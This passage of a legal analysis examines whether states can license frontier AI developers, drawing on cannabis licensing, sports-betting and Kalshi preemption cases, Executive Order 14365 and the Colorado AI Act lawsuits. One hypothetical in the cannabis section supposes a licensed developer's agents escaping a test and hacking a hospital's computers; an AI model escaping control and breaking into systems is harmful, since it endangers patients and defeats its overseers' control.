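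The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether states can favor local cannabis businesses. In February 2026 it declined to hear a Maryland case in which the lower court had avoided that question, according to Mondaq's *Can States Favor Local Cannabis Businesses?* (2026). In September, Gay's companies asked the Court to hear their case. Their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, by Jensen, Chemerinsky and DeVeaux (2026), argues that the Ninth Circuit's rule rewards states for building markets in contraband. Washington has asked for until January 19, 2027 to respond, according to Martinelli's *Washington Seeks Second Delay in U.S. Supreme Court Marijuana Residency Case* (2026).

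A state that licensed AI developers could not rely on the Ninth Circuit's exception, because selling access to an AI model is legal and there is therefore a lawful national market for judges to protect. A state that reserved its licenses for companies owned by residents would probably lose in all three circuits.

### Who takes the risk when federal policy changes

State cannabis licensing shows the risk of relying on a federal policy that the state doesn't control. The Cole memorandum lasted a little over four years. A state AI license could be just as short-lived if Congress preempted it.

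The two risks fall on different people, though. When Sessions withdrew the memorandum, cannabis licensees were in danger of prosecution because they had openly committed federal crimes and kept records of them. If Congress preempted an AI license, licensed developers would lose very little, and they would no longer have to apply for it. The losses would fall on the state, any private verifiers set up to serve the license system, and residents who had counted on its protection.

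An AI license is also harder for the federal government to disrupt. Sessions could act alone because federal law already banned cannabis, but an attorney general who dislikes state AI licenses has no such statute to enforce. Congress would have to pass one, or an agency would have to find the authority in an existing law and persuade the courts that the law grants it.

The comparison also holds in federal prosecutions, where a state license cannot excuse a federal crime. Suppose the developer from the earlier examples held both a development license and a deployment license, and its agents escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's computers. The federal law against computer hacking would apply just as if the company had no licenses. Evidence that a state had approved the test might help show that the company meant no harm. Federal investigators could also ask for the licensing agency's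 file, as the DEA did in Michigan, and that file would include whatever the developer had told the agency about its model's hacking abilities.

### Permission against prohibition

Most of what makes a cannabis business precarious would not affect an AI developer, because Congress has not banned frontier models. Developers have bank accounts, deduct their large wage bills and sue over contracts in federal court, and a state license would not change that.

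Another difference is that each state's marijuana market is separate. Taking the drug across state lines is still a federal crime for most sellers, and preventing it was one of Cole's priorities. A company that sells in ten states therefore generally has to grow its plants in all ten. Oregon's growers produce far more than Oregonians consume, and in 2019 the state passed a law to allow exports, but only if the federal government permits or tolerates them.

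Oregon's rules for its cannabis growers have little effect on a customer in Ohio, so it is easy to let each state decide for itself. But a state's condition on how a developer trains a frontier model can affect customers everywhere, which gives other states and Congress a much better reason to object. The success of separate state cannabis markets is therefore almost no evidence that separate state AI licenses would work.

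The biggest difference is the direction of the license. Colorado permits what Washington forbids. A state AI license would forbid what Washington allows.

The anti-commandeering doctrine protects a state's choice not to prohibit something, but it doesn't protect a state's own restrictions from preemption. Congress cannot make Colorado outlaw marijuana, because that would be an order to a state legislature. But if a state bars a company from training a model without permission, Congress can give the company a federal right to do so. Because that right is a rule for private businesses, it overrides the state's rule under ordinary preemption. States have permitted marijuana for decades despite the federal prohibition, but that doesn't show that a state could enforce an AI licensing requirement that Congress had preempted.

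Cannabis and AI licenses also differ in who would want to challenge them. A dispensary owner is very unlikely to ask a court to strike down the program that lets her stay open. Neighbors and other states did object to the cannabis programs, but they had trouble finding a court that would hear them. The federal government could have sued, but mostly chose not to. An AI license would restrict the companies that held it, and they have excellent lawyers. Even if a friendly administration promised never to sue a state over its AI license, or Congress passed a spending rider to prevent it from suing, a developer could still challenge the license in court immediately.

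The analogy would be close only if Congress forbade companies to train models above a certain size and a state licensed them to do it anyway. That state could refuse to help with enforcement, as California did with marijuana, but its refusal probably wouldn't matter. There have never been enough federal agents to close thousands of marijuana shops without local police. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, however, and their data centers are too big to hide.

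## Sports bets and event contracts, where a state license meets a federal one

New Jersey has twice resisted federal limits on its power over sports betting. In 2018 it won the right to allow bets that Congress had barred it from allowing. It is now trying to enforce its gambling laws against Kalshi, a federally approved exchange, and so far it has lost. The first case limits how Congress could block state AI licenses. The second closely resembles a dispute in which a state demands a license from a developer whose model already has federal approval.

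### What Congress may not order a state to do

The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992 barred most states from authorizing sports betting but didn't make the betting a federal crime. Congress relied on the states' own bans and forbade the states to lift them. In 2014, New Jersey repealed part of its ban to help its struggling casinos and racetracks, and the NCAA and the major sports leagues sued.

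The U.S. Supreme Court (2018) sided with New Jersey in Murphy v. NCAA. Seven justices agreed that Congress could not forbid a state from authorizing sports betting. Justice Alito's opinion applied two rules.

The first is that Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. The earlier anti-commandeering cases involved orders to act, while the 1992 act only barred states from acting. Alito thought this made no difference, since either way Congress was dictating what a legislature could vote for. SCOTUSblog reports that he called it a "direct affront to state sovereignty".

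The second rule concerns preemption. The leagues argued that the act preempted state law, as many federal statutes do. Alito replied that a preemption statute has to regulate private actors, either by restricting what they do or by giving them a right to do it. The ban on authorizing bets gave casinos no right to take them and imposed duties only on the states. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* makes the same distinction between regulating private actors and commanding state governments. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association (2018)* concludes that the decision slightly narrowed Congress's power to preempt.

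Congress could still have banned sports betting itself, but never did. By July 2025, nearly 40 states had legalized some form of it, according to Judge Roth's dissent in the Third Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (2026).

### A ban on state AI laws and nothing else

Suppose Congress passed a one-sentence law forbidding states to enforce any law that regulates AI models. The clause that the Senate struck from the 2025 budget bill came close to this. Hung argues that the clause strained the limits of preemption, and this argument is strongest under the second rule in Murphy.

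A state would argue that the sentence regulates only states, because it would give developers no federal rule to follow and mention no right of theirs. It would also confuse voters about whom to blame. If a model injured people in Ohio, they might fault legislators in Columbus whom Congress had forbidden to act, and the anti-commandeering doctrine exists partly to prevent that. A brief on California's side in *United States of America v. State of California et al* made a similar argument about a federal statute that stops states from restricting what their officials tell immigration authorities. It said the statute was invalid under Murphy because it "only regulates state actors, not private parties".

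Congress's defenders would point to the Airline Deregulation Act, whose preemption clause also addresses only the states. In Murphy, Alito used the clause as an example of valid preemption because, whatever its phrasing, it gives airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal limits. A court could likewise read a ban on state AI laws as giving developers a right to train and sell models free of state rules.

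The state could answer that the airline clause was part of a large federal scheme for regulating airlines, while a one-sentence AI law would not be part of one. Alito doesn't say in his opinion how much federal regulation is required. A post in Reason describes a similar ambiguity in federal limits on state taxes. Such a limit is in one sense an order to a legislature, but Murphy allows federal laws that confer rights on private parties.

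Congress probably has the stronger case here. The 1992 act stopped states from permitting sports betting, so it didn't protect any private person's freedom. A federal ban on state AI regulation would protect developers' freedom by stopping states from restricting them. The ban would be more vulnerable to legal challenge if it also stopped a state from deciding how its own agencies use AI, because that would regulate the state rather than a developer.

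Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence that gives companies a right to develop and offer AI models, so a state planning a license shouldn't count on Murphy to protect the license from a well-drafted federal statute.

### How Kalshi came to offer sports bets

Kalshi's customers trade event contracts. A contract on a football game might pay $1 if the Las Vegas Raiders win and nothing if they lose. If the contract costs 60 cents, a buyer makes 40 cents before fees if they win, and the price implies that the Raiders have about a 60 percent chance of winning.

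The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and similar contracts, approved Kalshi as an exchange in 2020 after a nine-month review. For years Kalshi mostly offered contracts on matters such as elections, the weather and box-office receipts. It added sports in January 2025, a month after a competitor did. Kalshi didn't need the commission's permission, because an exchange can certify that a new contract complies with federal law and start trading it the next business day. The commission can later review the contract and remove it.

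Sports made up more than 90 percent of Kalshi's trades in 2025 and 95 percent of its revenue. Customers could bet on point spreads, or combine several outcomes for a larger payout, as they can at a casino. The Ninth Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026) quotes the company's advertising, which called Kalshi "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states".

State regulators thought Kalshi was an unlicensed bookmaker. In March 2025 Nevada told it to stop or face civil or criminal action, and New Jersey and Maryland soon sent similar letters. Maryland's attorney general, quoted in CBS News' *Kalshi loses appeal to prevent Maryland from enforcing state gambling laws*, said state-licensed sportsbooks have to safeguard customers' data, refrain from deceptive advertising and stop marketing to people who are barred from betting. He said the federal rules were never designed to provide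 these protections.

### Exclusive jurisdiction, but over what?

Kalshi sued all three states, relying on two phrases in the Commodity Exchange Act. One gives the commission "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on an approved exchange. The other defines a swap to include a contract whose payout depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Kalshi argued that a contract on the result of the Super Bowl is a swap, because the result matters to sponsors, advertisers and television networks, and that no state may therefore demand a license to trade it.

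The states replied that the contracts are bets, whatever Kalshi calls them. Even if they are swaps, the states said, Congress never clearly took away the states' traditional power over gambling, and Kalshi can obey both federal and state law by getting a gaming license or staying out of the state.

The rulings vary widely from one jurisdiction to another. Most concern temporary orders, for which judges only had to estimate which side was likely to win in the end.

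| State | Winner in the federal district court | Winner on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Kalshi, April 9, 2025; then Nevada, November 2025 | Nevada, August 28, 2026 (Ninth Circuit) |
| New Jersey | Kalshi, April 28, 2025 | Kalshi, April 6, 2026 (Third Circuit) |
| Maryland | Maryland, August 1, 2025 | Maryland, November 17, 2026 (Fourth Circuit) |
| Tennessee | Kalshi, February 19, 2026 | Tennessee, September 2026 (Sixth Circuit) |
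| Ohio | Ohio, March 9, 2026 | Ohio, September 2026 (Sixth Circuit) |
| Arizona | Kalshi, May 5, 2026 | No ruling by late November 2026 |
| New York | New York, July 13, 2026 | No ruling by late November 2026 |

The Third Circuit read the definition of a swap literally and found that sports contracts fit it. It described the field that federal law occupies as trading on approved exchanges, not gambling, and held that a state ban would restore the patchwork of state rules that Congress had replaced in 1974. Kalshi had to show only a reasonable chance of winning, which is a lenient test. Judge Roth conceded in dissent that the contracts seem to fit the definition, but she thought Congress would have been much clearer if it had meant to turn a futures regulator into a national gambling commission.

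The Ninth Circuit agreed with Kalshi on the first phrase. It read "exclusive" literally and held that a state may not regulate swaps on an approved exchange. Kalshi lost on the second phrase because the judges read "associated with" to require an inherent economic consequence, so an indirect effect on advertisers was not enough.

Their best reason was that, on Kalshi's reading, everyone who bets on the Raiders at Caesars is breaking federal law. The bet would be a swap, and the act makes it illegal for ordinary people to trade swaps anywhere except on an approved exchange. The Third Circuit answered a similar objection about bingo and ping-pong by noting that the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission can refine the definition of a swap. But a large legal industry would then depend on two agencies' forbearance, and it's hard to believe that Congress intended this in a law about Wall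 Street.

The Sixth Circuit, too, held that the contracts are not swaps, according to Steptoe's *Market Makers And Emerging Disclosure Risks Facing Prediction Markets* (2026). On December 1, the full court declined to rehear the case, Perera reports in *6th Circ. Leaves Ohio, Tenn. Win Against Kalshi Intact* (2026).

Dreid (2026) reports in *4th Circ. Says Kalshi Isn't Exempt From Md. Gambling Laws* that the three Fourth Circuit judges each wrote separately. Judge Thacker said the contracts aren't swaps. Judge Gregory said it didn't matter whether they were, because Maryland could regulate them alongside the commission "until Congress and the CFTC are clear". The third judge would have ruled for Kalshi.

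In early September, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter, according to Law360's *NJ Urges Justices To Resolve Kalshi Sports Betting Split*. Perera (2026) reports in *States Urge Justices To Fix Prediction Markets' Legal 'Chaos'* that 39 states and the District of Columbia urged the justices on October 7 to take up the dispute. By early November the Court had three petitions before it, according to Vladeck's *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*. By late that month it had not announced whether it would hear any of them.

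### The commission changes its mind

In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC power to ban event contracts that involve gaming, terrorism, assassination or war if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The commission soon adopted a rule that exchanges "shall not list" such contracts, explaining that it wanted to prevent gambling through the futures markets.

The commission also fought Kalshi in court over contracts on elections. Kalshi argued in 2024 that elections aren't games. A few months before it started offering sports contracts, it told an appeals court that a contract on a sporting event was the classic example of gaming, and that "Congress did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets".

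The commission neither reviewed nor removed them. In February 2026, it filed a brief supporting the exchanges against Nevada. Its chairman, Michael Selig, wrote that it would "no longer sit idly by" while states undermined its exclusive jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Sued by Nevada After Ninth Circuit Clears the Way*. The commission had sued 12 states by mid-November, according to UA.News' *US court allows Maryland to apply gambling law to Kalshi*. It sued Utah the day before prosecutors there charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, and it sued Louisiana the day after a judge there temporarily halted several prediction markets.

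The commission still hadn't repealed its rule against gaming contracts when the Ninth Circuit ruled in August. It argued that the rule didn't cover sports, but the judges owed that reading no deference and didn't accept it. They treated the rule as a second reason to rule against Kalshi, because it made Kalshi's sports contracts unlawful even under federal law. The commission has proposed amending the rule, but the proposal has no legal effect.

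In November the commission went further and told exchanges to keep operating nationwide, although some courts had ordered Kalshi to stop in particular states. Keely (2026) reports in *CFTC Access Guidance Escalates Prediction Market Battle* that experts saw the guidance mainly as an effort to strengthen the agency's authority.

New York could do the most damage to Kalshi because the company is headquartered there. On November 20 the state asked for an order halting Kalshi's event contracts. The commission argued that such an order would force the company to shut down everywhere, but a federal judge refused that day to block the state's request, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi faces New York restraining order bid after remand* (2026).

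### If a federal agency approved frontier models

Suppose Congress created an agency to approve frontier models, and New York still required a deployment license for a model the agency had approved. A court would have to read the wording of the statute that gave the agency its power, because federal approval alone wouldn't settle whether the developer needed the state license.

If Congress gave a federal agency exclusive jurisdiction over the safety of frontier models, the state license would probably fall. The Third and Ninth Circuits disagree about sports bets, but both held that the words "exclusive jurisdiction" displace state law even though the sentence containing them doesn't mention preemption. Judge Gregory might require clearer language. But he was protecting a power over gambling that states have used throughout American history, and no state has a history of licensing AI developers.

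A federal statute that only required developers to register their models, without the word "exclusive", would probably let both federal and state governments regulate them. Virtual currency exchanges already register with the Treasury Department and hold state licenses. Some drafts in Congress propose federal registration of outside evaluators, which would give a developer an even weaker argument against state licensing because the evaluator would hold the registration.

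Congress might instead authorize a developer to offer a cleared model throughout the country. The developer would then be in Thomas Gibbons's position, and New York could not keep the model out. A state with a data center might still require a development license for the next model, because the federal authorization would cover only the sale of the cleared one.

Even an exclusive grant of jurisdiction covers only what Congress defines. If the agency had exclusive jurisdiction over models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a state might try to license the agents that companies build on those models. Developers would argue that the state was in effect licensing the models themselves. But if they read the federal definition broadly enough to cover every chess program, they would give judges a reason to narrow it, as the Ninth Circuit narrowed "swap".

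How the model got its federal approval could matter too. The Third Circuit treated Kalshi's contracts as presumptively approved because the company had certified them and the commission hadn't objected. The Ninth Circuit was more skeptical, reasoning that if Kalshi certified a life insurance policy as a swap and the commission failed to remove it, all 50 states could still regulate life insurance. A developer that certified its own model would therefore have a weaker claim against a state than one whose model the federal agency had tested and approved.

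Agency policy can determine whether state and federal law conflict. Congress has not changed the relevant definition since 2010. While the commission's policy was to keep gaming off the exchanges, an exchange that followed it offered no sports bets for a state to license. The conflict arose when the commission allowed sports bets to stay on the exchanges.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose the federal agency cleared only models that had passed strict tests of their hacking abilities, and New York's license required similar tests. The two governments would usually reach the same result, and a developer might not bother to sue. If a new agency head dropped the tests, New York's license would become the only obstacle to releasing some models, although neither the federal statute nor the state law had changed. The agency could worsen the conflict by requiring developers to offer every cleared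 model in all fifty states. If that requirement were valid and binding, a developer that New York had refused to license could not obey both governments.

An agency can change its rules only within the power Congress gave it, and since 2024 federal courts have decided for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. The Ninth Circuit also refused to let the commission ignore a rule that was still in force. If the commission repeals its ban on gaming contracts, that will remove the court's second reason for ruling against Kalshi, but not the court's holding that sports bets aren't swaps.

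The developer would be taking a serious risk if it released its model without the state license before the courts decided whether the federal approval was enough. Kalshi's founders have to appear in a Utah court on December 4 to face charges. Utah has also sued a trading firm that does business on Kalshi's exchange, and a state could similarly take action against a cloud company that hosted an unlicensed model. A developer based in California would face the most risk from its own state, for the same reason that Kalshi, which is based in New York, fears action there. Nevada can only stop Kalshi from serving people in Nevada, but an order against a company's headquarters may stop its business everywhere.

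## Executive Order 14365 and the lawsuits over Colorado's AI Act

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. He had no AI statute comparable to the one the Commodity Futures Trading Commission could cite when it sided with Kalshi against the states, so he told federal agencies to use their existing powers.

In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump complained that companies faced 50 sets of rules, that some states made them build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reached beyond state borders. He wanted Congress to write a national standard. Until it did, his agencies were to "check the most onerous and excessive laws".

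| Who had to act | What Trump told them to do | Could it displace a state law by itself? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Set up a task force to sue states over AI laws | No, a court has to agree | Created it in January 2026 and joined a suit against Colorado in April |
| Secretary of Commerce | List "onerous" state AI laws | No | Missed the March 11 deadline |
| Secretary of Commerce | Deny some broadband money to states on the list | No | Had excluded no state by the end of September |
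| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | Only if Congress has given it the authority | Its 90-day deadline starts when Commerce publishes the list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws | No, though the ban itself could | Proposed a statement in July |
| White House advisers | Draft a law for Congress | Only if Congress passes it | Published a framework in March |

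Trump's exemption for child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI applies only to the law his advisers were to draft, so the task force may still sue over any of them. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) overstates the exemption by describing child safety as exempt from the preemption effort.

### Lawsuits, a list and the broadband money

The attorney general could already sue a state whose law conflicted with the Constitution or a federal statute, and the order gave her no new grounds for doing so. Trump suggested arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them. A state law stays in force until a judge blocks it.

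Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. At first it sued nobody, partly because Commerce was supposed to list the laws to target, according to JD Supra's *March 2026* (2026). The list would have had no legal force of its own. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) points out that the Justice Department would still have needed to sue over each law and win an injunction, which could take years. In late April, more than a month after the deadline, Commerce had published nothing, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

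Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, merged the group into a new Super Intelligence Task Force in October 2026. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the new body focuses mostly on foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, but also coordinates the department's civil suits. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the task force took over the old group's staff and open matters. Because challenging state laws was the old group's only job and is now one of many, the department may bring fewer of these suits than the order suggested.

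The threat to withhold money can work without a court ruling. In 2021 Congress created a $42.45 billion program called BEAD to bring fast internet to places that lack it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department office that runs the program, expected $21 billion to remain after approving every state's construction plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). That averages $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories.

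Trump's order would deny states with "onerous" AI laws the part of their BEAD broadband funding not meant for construction, which could go to uses such as job training and telehealth. In some states, that part is much larger than the construction part. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that New Hampshire received $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million left for everything else. At the end of September, states were still waiting for NTIA to explain how they could spend the non-construction money.

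Congress may attach conditions to grants. In South Dakota v. Dole (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of a state's highway money if the state allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The president has no such power of his own. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that Trump could not withhold grants from San Francisco for limiting its cooperation with immigration officials, because Congress had not authorized him to.

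Congress did not mention AI laws when it created the broadband program. The administration would have to argue that Congress gave NTIA enough discretion over the leftover money to add this condition, and that the condition is related to broadband. Trump seems to have foreseen the difficulty, because he told NTIA to explain how differing state AI laws threaten the program. But requiring a license to train frontier models seems unlikely to make it harder to lay cable in rural areas.

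NTIA has already used the program to restrict other state laws. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FCC could not bar states from adopting net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The FCC had given up its authority over the subject, and an agency generally cannot preempt state law on something it has no power to regulate. (The same rule would be a serious obstacle to an FCC standard for AI models.) NTIA later added a grant term, Condition 50, that limits states' enforcement of net neutrality rules against providers that take the money.

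Consumer groups urged Governor Newsom to refuse $1.42 billion unless NTIA removed the condition (Keith, 2026, *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality*). California accepted the money in November but disputed the condition and said it still wanted to enforce its rules (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

An AI condition could work similarly. Trump told every agency to consider making states promise not to enforce conflicting AI laws for as long as they receive certain grants. If a state agreed, its licensing statute would remain valid, but a developer could ignore it.

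### Whether a president's policy can displace state law

The Supreme Court came close to answering this in Kansas v. Garcia (2020). Ramiro Garcia and two other immigrants who were not allowed to work in the United States used other people's Social Security numbers to get restaurant jobs in Kansas. A 1986 federal law requires new employees to show on a form that they may work, and it bars anyone from using the form, or information in it, except to enforce immigration law and a few other federal laws. The men had put the same numbers on their tax forms, so Kansas prosecuted them for identity theft. The Kansas Supreme Court threw out the convictions.

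The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the men's convictions by five votes to four. One argument for the men was that state prosecutions could interfere with federal officials' decisions about whom to charge. Justice Alito replied that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to "the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers". Anyone who claims that federal law displaces a state law must show that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a valid federal statute.

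The executive order is a weak basis for preempting state law under this rule, because its policy of minimal burdens on AI is only a preference of federal officers until Congress enacts it. A judge would therefore ask which statute a state license conflicts with, and the only statute Trump cites in the order as preempting state AI laws is the one on deceptive business practices.

The administration's lawyers could point out that the federal government supported Kansas in that case, so the justices did not have to consider a state law that federal officials opposed. The distinction probably would not help them, because Alito wrote that even if a state prosecution upset federal priorities, that would not be enough for preemption.

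They would do better to rely on foreign policy. In American Insurance Association v. Garamendi (2003), the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. No federal statute forbade the law, but the president had made agreements with Germany and other countries to settle claims on those policies another way. Five justices held that California was interfering with the president's foreign policy.

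The order is an instruction to Trump's own agencies, not an agreement with another country, although it describes AI as a race with adversaries. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court refused to let President George W. Bush override Texas's criminal procedure by memorandum, even though he was trying to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. If a president made an agreement with China on how to control frontier models, courts would be much more likely to strike down a state license that undercut it.

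### Colorado's act and the two complaints against it

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the only state law Trump singled out in the order. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or another important benefit. Developers of these systems, and businesses using them, had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included unintended differences in how a system's decisions affected people of different races or sexes. The act did not require a license or address catastrophic risk.

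Polis had doubts about the act when he signed it and asked legislators to improve it. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026.

xAI sued on April 9, 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). Its six claims rested mainly on the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports. The company argued that developing a model is an "expressive act", and that Colorado was forcing it to change its training data and its models' standing instructions to suit the state's views. It also argued that the act was too vague and regulated business outside Colorado.

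The Justice Department asked to join the suit on April 24. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) describes this as the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law. The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause alone. It mainly argued, in a passage quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, that the act compelled discrimination because a developer could prevent unequal results only by taking race, sex and religion into account when building the model. It also objected that the act exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

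If the argument about compelled discrimination is right, it would also apply to federal employment law. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has read federal law to forbid hiring tests that exclude far more Black applicants than white ones without a business reason, and an employer has to look at race to check whether its test does this. The objection to the diversity exemption was narrower and probably stronger, because the exemption openly treated some discrimination as acceptable. But a court could have struck down the exemption and kept the rest of the act.

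The department used neither of the grounds Trump had suggested in the order. The reason may be procedural, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join private suits about racial or sex discrimination that violates equal protection. The department's lawyers may also have doubted that they could win on preemption. The complaint's argument would be of little use in challenging a frontier license, because a rule that a developer must test whether its model can break into computer networks, for example, does not require anyone to consider race or sex.

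Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the act the same afternoon the Justice Department filed. The judge approved the freeze within hours and suspended the deadlines in the case, according to Cole in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. The judge had not found anything wrong with the act.

On May 14 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes it as lighter and focused on disclosure. Businesses will mostly have to tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them, and explain decisions that go against them. The original act never took effect, and neither xAI nor the department got a ruling on whether it was constitutional. Courts generally dismiss challenges to repealed laws, so a challenge to the replacement would need new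 claims.

Colorado began backing away from the act before the lawsuits. Legislators postponed it four months before Trump signed the order, and a group that Polis had convened proposed a replacement in March 2026, before xAI sued. The suits probably made the original version harder to defend.

### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On July 1, 2026, it announced a proposed statement on how the ban applies to AI companies (FTC, 2026). Its commissioners had approved the proposal 2–0.

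The commission reasons that AI companies have led customers, explicitly or implicitly, to expect models designed to answer accurately. A company therefore deceives customers if it secretly steers its model toward some other goal, though an unintentional error by the model is not deception. The commission adds that obeying a state law is no excuse, in a passage reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It concludes that federal law impliedly preempts a state law that requires deceptive steering.

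The commission again uses Colorado as its example. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed the rules at the center of the federal campaign. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the commission also objects to the replacement, because a developer might be liable when its customers discriminate and might quietly adjust its model to avoid liability.

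The best argument against the commission's theory is its own acceptance that a company can avoid deceiving people by telling them what its model is designed to do. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) describes the disclosures the commission wants as clear, conspicuous and repeated. Making them may be a nuisance, but a company that does so can comply with both federal and state law unless a state forbids the disclosures.

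The commission could fall back on obstacle preemption, the argument that a state law interferes with the purpose of a federal one. Arnold & Porter suggest the commission might argue that laws like Colorado's push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. But a court would have to find a purpose that conflicts with such laws in a statute that does not mention AI, and it would give little weight to the commission's own opinion.

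The Supreme Court dealt with a similar opinion in Wyeth v. Levine (2009). Diana Levine lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug and sued the manufacturer under Vermont law for failing to warn of the danger. The Food and Drug Administration had declared, in the introduction to a 2006 rule, that its approval of a drug's label preempted such suits. The Court ruled for Levine and refused to defer to the FDA's view, because Congress had not given the agency power to preempt state law. The FTC's proposed policy statement is weaker still, since it isn't attached to a binding rule.

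The privacy group EPIC (2026) told the commission that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a consumer protection law. In a joint comment with other groups, the digital rights group EFF (2026) called the proposal a prior restraint on speech. That seems wrong, because companies would not need the commission's approval before releasing a model. The groups' other complaint, that officials would decide which answers are accurate enough, is more persuasive. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reports that the commission also has no test for telling a deliberate distortion from an honest mistake, and has given no date for a final version of the proposal.

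If a state licensed a model on condition that it refuse to explain how to make nerve agents, nobody would be deceived, because users can see a refusal and the developer can publish its policy on refusals. One could still say that the state was suppressing a truthful output, since the explanation might be accurate. A licensing state could protect itself by making all conditions on outputs public and letting developers explain them to customers.

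### A memo to Utah and an accord with the companies

In a February 2026 memo to Utah's Senate leadership, White House officials wrote that they were "categorically opposed" to HB 286, an AI bill, and considered it "unfixable". Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who used to work at Google, sponsored the bill, which did not become law. It would have required large AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and protecting children, and would have protected whistleblowers.

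A White House memo has no legal force, but Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, and its leaders can stop a bill by never scheduling a vote. Those leaders are Republicans, with good reasons to avoid a quarrel with a Republican president. Fiefia's disclosure bill was much less demanding than a licensing requirement. If the White House would not discuss amendments even to that bill, which came from its own party, a licensing bill in a similar state would be very hard to pass.

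The order did much less to deter Democratic states. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act just over a week after Trump signed the order, and Illinois and California passed their audit and verification laws in 2026.

On September 29, 2026, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

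The accord, like the federal government's voluntary testing agreements, cannot preempt a state license. Its effect on legislators is harder to judge. Developers can now argue that audits are already coming and that a state scheme would only add paperwork. Legislators can reply that a company may leave the accord at any time, and that companies that have promised outside audits can hardly call such audits unworkable.

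### What a licensing state should expect

A state that enacts a licensing law should expect a lawsuit before its agency receives an application. xAI sued Colorado 82 days before the act was to take effect, and the Justice Department followed 15 days later. The department may also support a developer without a list from the Commerce Department. In August 2026, it backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). A developer could make its arguments about speech and interstate commerce without federal help, so the department would add lawyers and publicity more than new legal arguments.

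The greater danger is an agreement like Weiser's. Colorado lost little by freezing an act it was about to replace. If a state froze a licensing requirement for a year, developers could release models that its agency would have refused, and the state could not recall any weights they had published. Legislators could reduce the damage by making testing and incident reporting separate duties that would continue if the state suspended its approval requirement.

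A state that thinks it might lose also has a financial reason to repeal or soften its law before final judgment. A developer that wins a final judgment on a First Amendment claim can usually recover its legal fees from the state. But in Lackey v. Stinnie (2025), the Supreme Court held that Virginia drivers who had won only a preliminary injunction could not recover their fees after the legislature repealed the law they were challenging.

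The threat to withhold broadband money appears to have had less effect because the administration has not yet named the states that would lose it. California could manage without its share, since its annual budget is more than $300 billion. Losing $200 million would hurt New Hampshire more, and the state would gain little from licensing an industry that is mostly elsewhere.

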